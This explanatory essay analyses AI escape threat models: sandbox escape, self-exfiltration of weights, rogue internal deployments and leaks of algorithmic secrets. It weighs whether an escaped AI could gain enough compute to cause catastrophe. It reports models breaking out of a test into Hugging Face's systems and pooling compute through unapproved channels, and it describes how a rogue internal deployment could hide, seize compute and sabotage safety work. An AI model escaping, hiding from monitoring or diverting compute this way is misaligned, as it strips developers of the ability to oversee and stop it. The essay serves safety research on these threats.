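# AI Escape and Stolen Algorithmic Secrets: Could an Escaped AI Find Enough Computing Power to Cause Catastrophe?

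## What it means for an AI to escape, and what it could take with it

In the broadest sense, an AI escapes when it gets beyond the limits its developer set. The systems considered here are large models that run on specialised chips in data centres and increasingly work as agents, writing and running programs, operating other software and continuing a task for hours. AI safety researchers worry about escape because developers can correct or switch off a misbehaving system only while they control the machines it runs on.

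An AI that escaped from a leading project, meaning the company or state programme with the most capable AI and the computing power to develop it further, would also leave the project's chips behind, because only software can travel over a network. Whether that loss would prevent a catastrophe depends partly on what counts as one. In Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (2024), Buck Shlegeris, who works on ways to use AI safely even when nobody can trust it, reserves the word for an unacceptable end result, such as an AI amassing power, starting a war or building a superintelligence, and does not apply it to the escape itself. By this definition, an AI could escape and still fail to cause a catastrophe because it lacked the means.

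### Weights, secrets and compute

The valuable part of a trained model is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a model in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* as "just a large file of numbers on a server". Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable chips. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) treats protecting the weights as the top priority, because a thief would get the product of everything the developer spent on data, research and computing power, with almost nothing to prevent them from abusing it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

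Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished techniques and know-how that make AI cheaper to train or more capable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls them "algorithmic insights" and counts algorithms, together with compute and data, among the three main inputs to modern AI. A company can keep its weights on a few well-guarded servers, but its secrets are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff, and they can leak through a careless conversation or a screen that a visitor sees. Someone who studies the weights can also recover some of the techniques behind them. A leak could save a rival years of research, but the rival would still need chips to train a model with the leaked techniques.

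Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. Because chips differ, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents. The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and a newer chip that does twice as many operations per second counts as two. The unit is rough because it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which both matter a good deal when thousands of chips work on a single model. A small cluster is anything from one server to a few thousand H100-equivalents, well under 1% of what a leading project has.

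If someone steals a model's weights or an algorithmic secret by copying them, the owner still has the original. Compute requires physical chips, so anyone who wants it has to own chips, rent them or use somebody else's. Weights are made using algorithmic secrets and compute, so an AI that has only its own weights has the result of past research and compute but lacks the means to make a successor.

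### Running a model and training a better one

Running a model, which engineers call inference, means loading its weights into the memory of enough chips to hold them and passing each prompt through. A large model may need a whole server or several, and further chips allow more copies to work at once. Training is the process that sets the weights. The developer puts an enormous quantity of text and practice tasks through the model and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. This can occupy a very large number of chips for weeks or months, and researchers use more compute beforehand on trial runs to find out which methods work. Fine-tuning is a short further round of training on existing weights. It takes far less compute than the original training and usually changes a model's behavior more than it adds to its abilities.

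Jan Leike, who worked at OpenAI on alignment (getting AI to pursue the aims its developers intend), discussed what this means for an escaped model in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023). To keep itself running elsewhere, the model would need only enough skill to install and debug existing inference software. To stay competitive, it would need a better model, and Leike thought it would most likely fail to build one and so lose influence as its abilities became outdated. Building one takes a great many GPUs, the chips that run most AI, and world-class skill in machine learning. If the model had that skill, its original owner could also use it to improve AI, provided the owner's alignment methods were good enough. The model could try to fine-tune itself into something smarter, but Leike saw no clear way of doing so. It would also face the alignment problem itself, with no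 assurance that its improved version would keep its goals.

Leike wrote that the best models were "still pretty bad" at the dangerous tasks that researchers tested. That is no longer true, and the part of his argument that relies on models lacking skill has weakened with every generation since. The part about GPUs does not seem to depend on how capable the model is. But a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software and progress accelerates with no additional chips, could undermine it. One objection is that researchers find better algorithms by running compute-heavy experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists this among the strongest objections to such an explosion. It applies to a leading project with all its data centres, and even more strongly to an AI on a small cluster.

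### Four events that go by one name

People use the word "escape" for different things. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, applied it to models that had got out of internal tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Other writers mean an AI that has copied itself to a machine its developer cannot reach. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, warns that without finer terms people misunderstand each other, and that the public may overreact to some incidents and ignore others. For questions about compute, the useful distinction is between what leaves the developer's systems and what stays.

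| Event | What leaves the company | What stays | Can the developer stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox escape | The AI's actions, and any data it sends | Weights and compute | Yes, once somebody notices |
| Self-exfiltration | A copy of the weights | The original weights, the compute and most of the secrets | Not the copy |
| Leak of algorithmic secrets | Knowledge of methods | Weights, compute and the company's own knowledge of the methods | No; nobody can recall knowledge |
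| Rogue internal deployment | Nothing need leave | Everything, with part of the compute now serving the AI | Yes, at worst by closing the data centre |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that a sandbox is an isolated virtual computer that carries out a model's actions, such as editing a presentation. The model's weights normally run on other machines, which send instructions to the sandbox and receive the results. An AI that breaks out of its sandbox may therefore reach the open internet without getting any closer to its weights. Escaping the sandbox could be a step towards taking the weights, but the AI would still have to get past other machines with their own defences.

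Self-exfiltration means that an AI copies its own weights to machines its developer does not control. Leike distinguishes this from theft by outsiders because no earlier software with such broad skills could have broken out of its developer's systems. The copied weights do nothing until they run on chips. If they run outside the developer's machines and control, the result is a rogue external deployment, which outside thieves can also cause without the AI's help. The idea of self-exfiltration hardly applies to open-weight models, since their developers give the weights away at release.

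Unlike the other cases, a leak of algorithmic secrets releases only methods, which cannot act by themselves. An AI, an employee or a spy might leak them, and the harm depends on who receives them and how many chips the recipient has.

### Who can still switch it off

Leike treats self-exfiltration as a threshold because the model's owner loses control of it. He counts a model as under control if its owner can take it down, restrict access to it, move it to another server or delete it. Such a model may still do harm, through an accident, misuse or its own intent, but the owner can stop it once they notice, which limits further damage. The owner loses that power when the model is on someone else's server. They can write to whoever runs the machine, but that person may not answer or may not want to help. The owner also cannot undo the escape later, because copies and backups are easy to make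 and someone would have to find every one.

Leike therefore argued that a company whose model could copy itself out needs good evidence that the model would not seriously try, since being able to leave is different from being inclined to. He also thought the line was practical to hold, because every company already has commercial reasons to protect its weights. An escaped model might find a niche that pays its cloud bills, quite possibly a criminal one, or it might try to sabotage efforts to police rogue AI. Leike thought this could cause a lot of chaos without necessarily being catastrophic. His argument establishes that the developer can no longer stop a model that has escaped, but how much harm follows depends on what the model can do with the resources it finds.

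Leike equated controlling a model with having it on one's own servers, as a rule of thumb for the near future. Shlegeris defines a rogue deployment as one in which a model runs without the developer's safety measures, and it can be external or internal. An external one runs on hardware the developer does not control, where the new operator can also fine-tune away the model's safety training. An internal one runs in the developer's own data centre, so Leike's rule would wrongly count the model as controlled. An AI that does development work there might start it, as might an employee, or hackers who had broken in but could not get the weights out. The developer could still shut it down, but may not know it is running.

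Shlegeris worries about both kinds because they let an AI run without monitoring. Unless an AI is vastly more capable than people, it must take a great many actions to gain power on a global scale, and each one gives the developer's monitoring a chance to catch it. Escaping that monitoring may take far fewer steps than the catastrophe itself.

A developer can counter the two kinds in different ways. Weights are bulky, so a limit on how much data may leave the building could reveal or block an attempt to take them. An unauthorised program running among thousands of legitimate ones is harder to spot, but the developer can, at great expense, shut down the whole data centre. Shlegeris suspected that internal deployments might be the bigger problem, mostly because he was optimistic about simple measures against exfiltration. He added that much depends on whether AI research agents need direct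 access to the weights.

Internal and external deployments differ just as much in compute. An external deployment starts with none of the leading project's chips, while an internal one runs on them. Shlegeris gives a very wide range for how much compute an internal one might control, from an AI that diverts a job with an allowance of 100 GPU-hours (about four days' work for one chip) to one that has compromised a data centre so thoroughly that it uses most of the compute there without anyone noticing. He also thinks that a tiny internal deployment, such as ten GPUs for an hour, could be a step towards a more lasting one. So the premise that an AI loses its compute when it escapes holds only for external deployments, because an AI that stays inside keeps access to the chips as long as nobody finds out.

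### When the actions leave and the weights stay

The definitions are hard to apply when an AI acts on machines across the internet while its weights remain on the company's servers. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a sandbox escape by any definition, but neither of OpenAI's public accounts describes a copy of the weights leaving. OpenAI (2026) reported that it later deactivated and encrypted the main model and cut off researchers' access to it. Because the company still had the powers that Leike's test requires, by that test it never lost control of the model, even though it had lost control of what the model was doing.

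It is less clear whether this was also a rogue internal deployment. OpenAI started the test runs itself, which counts against the label. But it had left out safeguards its public products have, and it found that agents from separate runs had pooled their work and computing power through unapproved channels. "Sandbox escape" still seems the better name, though the pooling shows that an AI can use more compute than its developer intended without any chips leaving the building.

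In a harder case, the model stays at the company while its scaffold, the program that stores its notes, sends it each new prompt and acts on its replies, runs on an outside machine. Every step of the agent's reasoning would still pass through the company's servers, even though the agent might seem to be loose on the internet. The company could stop it by refusing its requests, if it could tell them from legitimate ones. The agent could therefore use a leading project's chips only as long as the project kept serving it. These cases would count as full escapes only if the AI could keep running after its developer had shut down every machine the developer owned. Sourbut, writing in October 2026, counted breaking out of containment and breaking into other people's systems as things that AI had already done, and full escape as still hypothetical.

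An AI that escaped in the full sense would have its weights, perhaps some of its developer's secrets, and at first only the chips it could find. It could try to get more compute by using other people's illicitly or by colluding with another AI project that has plenty. It could manage with little compute, either by improving itself on a small cluster or by doing great harm with the abilities it already had. Or it could make its own compute by building an industry to produce chips and the power to run them. The question is whether any of these routes could lead to catastrophe while the leading project, and everyone else with more compute, is free to respond.

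## Why an escaped AI starts with far less computing power

The main reason to doubt that an escaped AI could cause a catastrophe is that other AIs, running on far more chips, would stay ahead of it. The reasoning rests on four premises:

1. A few AI projects have a large share of the world's compute.
2. A project with more compute can train better models and run more copies of them.
3. An AI that escapes has very little compute, at least at first.
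4. Some of the projects with plenty of compute also have models about as good as the one that escaped.

If all four hold, the escaped AI is behind from its first day and falls further behind as long as the projects keep working. Others can do anything it tries, such as research, paid work or finding flaws in software, on a far larger scale. This is true even if nobody finds the escaped AI or switches it off.

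### Who has the chips

The most detailed public counts of AI chips come from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. New chips take weeks or months to install, so perhaps 16 million were running by then if the usual delay is one quarter, or 12 million if it is two.

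Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. But the owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on and rent it from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but roughly half of that goes to its cloud business, and search and advertising take a share of the rest. A developer's advantage in a race with an escaped AI therefore depends on how many chips it can use for that race, whoever owns them.

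Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing power that five American developers each used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
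| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together these come to about 6.1 million chips, which is 38% of the world's running AI chips if 16 million were running and about half if 12 million were. So a few projects do not have nearly all the compute. Smaller developers, companies that serve open-weight models, and systems that recommend videos or generate images account for much of the rest. Most of those chips are already used for paid work, but there are far more of them than any escaped AI would need.

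Developers seldom disclose how many chips they have, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates the numbers using models based on power capacity, spending and press reports, with some guesswork. The estimate for OpenAI is among the more reliable ones because the company has published the power capacity of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. An error of a factor of two could change how the companies rank, but it would hardly affect a comparison with an AI that has a thousandth as much computing power.

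The largest single data centres now have about as much computing power as whole companies had a year ago. In November 2026 Epoch AI put Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas had 1.02 million and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had 818,000, followed by Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta with about 770,000 each. Epoch AI calculates that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

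The leading companies' share of the world's compute is probably rising. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to grow roughly fourfold over the year, while the world total grew about threefold. At those rates, two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. The chip analyst Dylan Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects their share to rise faster, because the two companies earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. Their spending makes this believable. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the three months to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.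 Such growth cannot continue for long without a much larger chip industry, but while it lasts it strengthens the case that an escaped AI would start with far less compute than these companies.

### A thousand to one

Suppose the leading project has 2 million H100-equivalents and the escaped AI has 2,000, a gap of a thousand to one. The project's figure is slightly above the estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's compute did grow fourfold in 2026, it now has about 7 million and the gap is more than three thousand to one, so the example understates the project's lead.

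The figure of 2,000 chips for the escaped AI is an assumption, and of the two numbers being compared, it is the one that could change the argument. It is towards the upper end of what counts as a small cluster, and about one eight-thousandth of the chips that were running worldwide at the end of 2025. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Its fleet averaged roughly a million H100-equivalents over the year, so each cost about $16,000. At that price, 2,000 would cost about $32 million a year. A customer with no large contract would pay more, and rental prices rose by around 30% in early 2026. An escaped AI might avoid paying by using chips illicitly, and if it could get 100,000 that way, the gap would shrink to twenty to one.

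If a model has a trillion weights and needs one byte of memory for each, the escaped AI could load 125 copies on its 2,000 chips, and the project could load 125,000. Each copy occupies about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, so a copy needs at least 13 chips, which in practice means two standard servers of eight chips each.

Each loaded model can work on many tasks at once because the chips process prompts in batches, so there are more agents at work than loaded models. How many more depends on the size of the model and the length of its tasks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist worldwide if they all ran on cheap models. The growth figures imply a world stock of roughly 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, which would mean about 40 agents per H100-equivalent. With a large model working on long tasks, there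 would be far fewer agents per H100-equivalent, perhaps only one.

| Agents per H100-equivalent | Escaped AI with 2,000 | Project with 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a large model on long tasks) | 2,000 | 2 million |
| 10 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 40 (cheap models, upper bound) | 80,000 | 80 million |

The ratio is the same in every row, but the absolute numbers matter too. Even in the first row, the escaped AI has the workforce of a fair-sized company, and its agents work around the clock. Although it is small by comparison, it might do serious harm without ever catching up.

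Each copy of an escaped AI is as capable on fewer chips as it was in the data centre. But the project can run more copies, let them reason for much longer about a hard problem, and train new models. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, at the same time. If "dozens" means between 25 and 50, each run would use 20,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents. The escaped AI would need ten to twenty times as long to complete one such run, even if it used every chip it had and left none to run itself. Better methods have since greatly reduced the computing power needed to match GPT-4, but a model of 2023 standard would be of little use to the escaped AI anyway.

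A project with a thousand times as many chips as the escaped AI would get less than a thousand times as much done, because its agents would duplicate some of each other's work and wait for each other's findings. The project also needs some of its chips to serve customers. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. With a similar split, the project's advantage in research compute would be closer to five hundred to one.

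The ratio also overstates the project's advantage because an escaped AI can put all its compute into its own aims, while the project uses almost none to oppose it. The project could easily match the escaped AI's compute by setting aside one chip in a thousand for defence, but somebody would first have to notice the threat and decide to do so. Until then, the project uses its 2 million chips to answer customers' questions and train the next model, which restrains the escaped AI only indirectly, by making the rest of the world more capable.

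### Going stale

The gap also grows with time. Leike expected an escaped model's abilities to become outdated because it could not compete at building new models. If the project's compute quadruples every year while the escaped AI stays at 2,000 H100-equivalents, the project's advantage grows from 1,000-fold to 4,000-fold after one year and 16,000-fold after two. To keep the gap at 1,000-fold, the escaped AI would need 8,000 H100-equivalents after one year and 32,000 after two, which would amount to a sizeable data centre.

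Counting H100-equivalents probably understates an escaped AI's disadvantage, because newer chips are better at running agents than their raw speed suggests. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. A project that keeps buying the latest hardware gets this benefit, unlike an escaped AI that uses whatever chips it found.

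An escaped AI that doesn't improve keeps its abilities, but they become less valuable as other people's AI finds and repairs the flaws it could have exploited and offers the same work for less money. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. An escaped AI that sold its work would therefore have to do more each month for the same income, or improve. It is probably most dangerous, relative to everyone else, soon after it escapes.

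All of this assumes that someone with more compute has a model of similar quality. That assumption is weaker than the ones about chips. If the AI came from a project well ahead of its rivals, the rivals would need months to produce anything as good. Until then, they would be using very large numbers of weaker agents against a few thousand stronger ones. Those numbers may make up for the difference in searching a large amount of code, but they may not help with a problem that the weaker model cannot solve at all.

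The project that lost the AI still has the original weights and a thousand times the compute, so it can run the same model on a far larger scale. But if the model escaped to pursue its own aims, the remaining copies presumably share those aims, and the project could hardly rely on them to oppose the escaped AI. It might have to use an older model that it trusts more, which would give it more agents than the escaped AI has, but less capable ones. This problem largely disappears if thieves took the weights or someone told the model to leave, because the remaining copies are then as trustworthy as they were before.

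### An AI that stays inside keeps the chips

An AI that wanted to use its developer's compute would do better to stay. In Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that a rogue internal deployment could be substantially worse than self-exfiltration because the AI might have access to much more compute and could interfere with important work inside the company.

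In the worst case Greenblatt describes, the AI uses a large fraction of the company's compute, say a quarter, without anyone noticing, and can tamper with any program running in the data centre. In the running example, a quarter is 500,000 H100-equivalents, 250 times what the escaped AI has. He writes that the AI could use this compute to do its own AI research, develop weapons or make better plans for gaining power. It could also alter the company's experiments and training runs, and so sabotage research on making future models safe and interfere with how the company applies its safety methods to them. He concludes that such an AI would have de facto control over the company's core operations. An escaped AI would have no privileged access, and he expects other actors with similar models and more compute to outpace it.

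This compares the worst case of an internal deployment with a typical escape. An internal deployment with only a few hundred chips would have less compute than the escaped AI in the example, and the company could still shut it down. Greenblatt calls the viability of rogue internal deployments "quite unclear". He thinks one that used a large fraction of the compute would be most plausible once AIs do most AI research by themselves, because people would then know less about what all the chips were doing, and the AIs might work too quickly and coordinate too closely for human checks to catch them.

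So he ranks the events mainly by how bad they could be and leaves open how likely each one is. His ranking supports the compute argument about escape, since he places self-exfiltration lower mainly because an escaped AI would lack chips. But the compute argument gives a company no reason to worry less about a misaligned AI that stays inside.

Greenblatt thinks an escaped AI could still be dangerous. Attack might be so much easier than defence that a small force is enough, or the AI might ally with a government that has plenty of compute but couldn't steal the model.

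### If the leading projects stop

An escaped AI becomes outdated only if others keep advancing. Many people who worry about AI would like the leading projects to pause at some point so that safety research can catch up, but an escaped AI would not be bound by an agreement to pause.

A short pause in AI development would change little. Suppose every leading project stopped training and adding chips, while the escaped AI somehow quadrupled its compute each year, as fast as the richest companies have managed with tens of billions of dollars. After six months it would have 4,000 H100-equivalents, and the leading projects would still have five hundred times as much. Catching up would take five years, because five quadruplings multiply its compute by 1,024. If it could only double its compute each year, it would need ten years. An AI that found much better methods could catch up in ability before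 it caught up in chips, but whether it could find them in time depends on how fast research can go with little compute.

How highly Greenblatt ranks self-exfiltration depends on how long a developer would pause, because he thinks an escape matters less if nobody was going to pause for long anyway. He has in mind a developer willing to pause for about six months, and in that case he ranks self-exfiltration below both internal deployments and the sabotage of useful work. If a pause of more than five years seemed likely, he would potentially move it above getting useful work out of AIs.

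The effect of a pause depends on what it covers. If governments ban training more capable models but let companies keep running existing ones, the escaped AI stops falling behind in ability but is still outnumbered a thousand to one. The companies could use their models to repair software and watch for intruders, to the extent that they trust them. If governments also require companies to leave their chips idle, both advantages shrink. A pause by a single company would hardly help the escaped AI, because the company's competitors would carry on.

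An escaped AI could also prevent a pause, even if it never caught up with other AI projects. Governments might refuse to hold back their own projects if they believed that an AI outside anyone's control was still improving. Greenblatt warns that a rogue external deployment might make pauses or slowdowns unworkable "in ways that are quite lethal". Even a small, outdated AI could do lasting damage this way, because the fear that it might catch up would be enough to keep everyone else racing. How much governments should fear this depends on how quickly the AI could improve, and they would probably have to decide with very little information about that.

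### When anyone can download a model nearly as good

Open-weight models also weaken the case for worrying about escape, because every open-weight release puts a capable model outside its developer's control, just as an escape would. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI described open-weight models such as DeepSeek's as not too far behind in quality and thought demand for them might be surging.

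Open-weight models can already do things that would be worrying in an escaped AI. Bogaart and colleagues describe offline tests in which one such model, GLM 5.3, produced working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox without human input, for about $1,000 each. It did not succeed against Chrome. Anyone with a few servers can run such a model now, so an escape adds only the escaped model's advantage over the best model that is free to download.

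How long that difference lasts depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best released ones. If the lag is six months, a released model that escapes has about six months before anyone can download its equal. An unreleased internal model would also have the time the company would have waited before releasing it. The lag limits how long an escaped AI can stay ahead of the public without improving, and this limit is much tighter than the one the leading projects' compute puts on its chances of catching up with them.

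An escape could still do harm. Greenblatt writes that where a model is already open-weight, or many actors have stolen it, self-exfiltration "isn't that bad on top of this", but he would still rather human actors had the model than rogue AIs. A criminal who runs an open-weight model usually wants money and has to live in the same world as everyone else, but this may not be true of an AI with its own aims. An escaped AI could also use newer open-weight models to avoid becoming entirely outdated. It would then face another form of Leike's alignment problem, because a model that somebody else trained would not share its aims.

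Open-weight models also give an escaped AI more competitors. Greenblatt remarks that if the market in rogue AI activity is already efficient, further escaped AIs will not be able to run many copies. In an efficient market, people who use AI for fraud or extortion would already have taken the profitable opportunities and bid up the price of any compute they could use for those crimes. A newcomer with an equally good model would make little profit and would struggle to pay for more chips.

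That is plausible for an escaped AI that is about as capable as the open-weight models around it. A much better one could do work the others could not and use the income to rent more compute. Its advantage would again last only as long as the lag, so it would have months, and probably not years, to grow beyond 2,000 chips.

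## What stolen algorithmic secrets are worth without a large cluster

An escaped AI that could not get more chips might still be able to use its developer's algorithmic secrets to train a model of a given quality with less compute than others need. Whether the secrets could make up for having a thousandth of the leading project's chips depends on how much compute they save, and on whether they save as much on a small cluster as on a large one.

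### Ideas that fit into a conversation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort algorithmic secrets by the stage at which they help. The best-known example for training is the transformer, the neural-network design behind almost all of today's language models. After training, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the model give more of the kind they prefer. Other methods make a finished model cheaper to run, such as quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on fewer chips. All of these are public now, but each would have been valuable if its inventors had kept it secret. Someone who had learned of RLHF before its publication could have improved every language model they trained from then on, though the secret alone would not have given them a model to use.

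Such ideas can be small enough to leak in conversation. Experts in the study said that the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Other secrets are much larger, such as a company's own training system, which may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. The study found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people at the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, although probably only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. He still thought companies could protect them. Some trading firms keep their edge for years, even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

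To work out what protection would require, RAND held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 experts in AI research, safety and security. The experts rated what adversaries of different strengths could do and how well various defences would hold. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings and adjusted the defences that looked too weak or stronger than necessary. This produced five security levels, each of which includes the measures of the levels below it.

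| Level | Adversary it should stop | What it asks of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Basic security |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Normal good practice in the industry |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal classification of data, separated networks, a programme against insider threats |
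| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state behind them | Isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication |
| 5 | A thousand leading experts with years and up to $1 billion | Stricter versions of the same, probably with government help |

The experts worried most about people, including employees who say too much, because technical controls alone cannot prevent that. The study's main principle is therefore to divide knowledge so that few employees know the whole of anything important. RAND thinks an ordinary company could probably reach the third level. The top two levels would change researchers' daily work more than protecting weights would, because the company would have to restrict conversations and documents as well as servers.

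These adversaries are people with limited money and time, so an AI that does research inside the company fits the scheme badly. The closest match is the insider at level 3, but a human insider usually knows one part of the work, while an AI with wide access could read most of the company's code and documents. It seems safest to assume that an AI capable of taking its own weights could also take many of its developer's methods.

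### From years of research to numbers of chips

Researchers usually measure better methods by the compute they save. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the chips, anyone who knows it in effect has twice as many chips. RAND's figure for the rate of improvement comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

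At that rate, a lead of *t* months cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 2^(*t*/8), so a two-year lead cuts it eightfold. Making up for a 1,000-fold shortage of chips would take about ten halvings, which is a lead of 80 months, or a little over six and a half years. There is no public evidence that any company is that far ahead of published research. The short lag of open-weight models suggests a much smaller lead, and a six-month lead would cut the computing power needed by a factor of 1.7.

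Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a rough way to convert such factors into ability. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams written for people, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute (chips and better methods combined). Redwood Research therefore equates a tenfold increase with about one standard deviation, with big error bars. At that rate, an eightfold increase would lift a model that scores like an average candidate to about the top fifth, and a 1,000-fold increase would lift it to about the top one in 700.

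The eight-month figure is uncertain. In a summary of the same title for Epoch AI, Ho (2024) gives a range of 5 to 14 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists two other estimates close to eight months, one of about threefold a year from a study of open models and a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

Other figures are much higher or lower. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year inside AI companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), estimates a gain of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, including methods applied after the main training. It bases this on models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level of ability with less training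 compute than any earlier model. By contrast, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds a gain of 1.6-fold a year, or about 2.2-fold with better training data, in a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Years of progress that equal 1,000 times the chips | Worth of a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
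| Contest on eight chips, data held fixed | 1.6-fold | 15 | 2.6-fold |
| Halving every 14 months | 1.8-fold | 12 | 3.3-fold |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8-fold | 6.6 | 8-fold |
| Halving every 5 months | 5.3-fold | 4.2 | 28-fold |
| Rumours from AI companies | 10-fold | 3 | 100-fold |
| MIRI, low and high | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2.5 to 1.7 | 256-fold to 3,600-fold |

Only the rate in the last row is fast enough for a two-year lead to make up for a thousandfold shortage of computing power. Unlike the other rows, it measures how little computing power later developers needed to match a level of ability that others had already reached, when they could read the leaders' papers and often learn from their models. If that rate continues, an escaped AI could match today's best models on a small cluster within a few years, but so could almost anyone else.

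### What changed in 2026

Most of these estimates stop at 2023 or 2025. Newer evidence comes from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November 2026. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards, although publishing it would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

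The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code that the company had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

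Dividing the eight months by seven would be a mistake, because a model's loss falls when its developer uses more chips as well as when the methods improve, and the graph alone cannot separate the two. The sevenfold increase is also measured from an unusually slow period, when OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although they were nearly three years apart.

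In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the bend in the graph. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI released a backlog of human work and then added chips it had previously been unable to use well. The measurement is also in doubt because the sample was small and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into units. Mowshowitz still thinks the acceleration is real, and quotes a METR employee who thinks compute savings are a very large part of the recent speed-up in AI research.

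The new data make it likely that methods are now improving faster than they did up to 2023, but they don't give a new halving time. Faster improvement would make a fresh leak more valuable but also outdated sooner. If methods improve tenfold a year, stealing six months' worth of secrets initially cuts the computing power needed by a factor of three. A year later, the company that lost them has methods ten times better than the stolen ones.

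### An edge over everyone but the owner

Stolen algorithmic secrets give an escaped AI an advantage only over people who don't know them, and the project it stole them from still knows them. If the AI has 2,000 H100-equivalents, the project has 2 million, and both use the same methods, the project has a thousand times as much effective compute. This gap then grows faster than the gap in chips, because the project keeps improving its methods. If over two years the project's chips grew fourfold a year and its methods improved eightfold in total, its effective compute would end up 128,000 times the AI's, unless the AI gained chips or made discoveries of its own.

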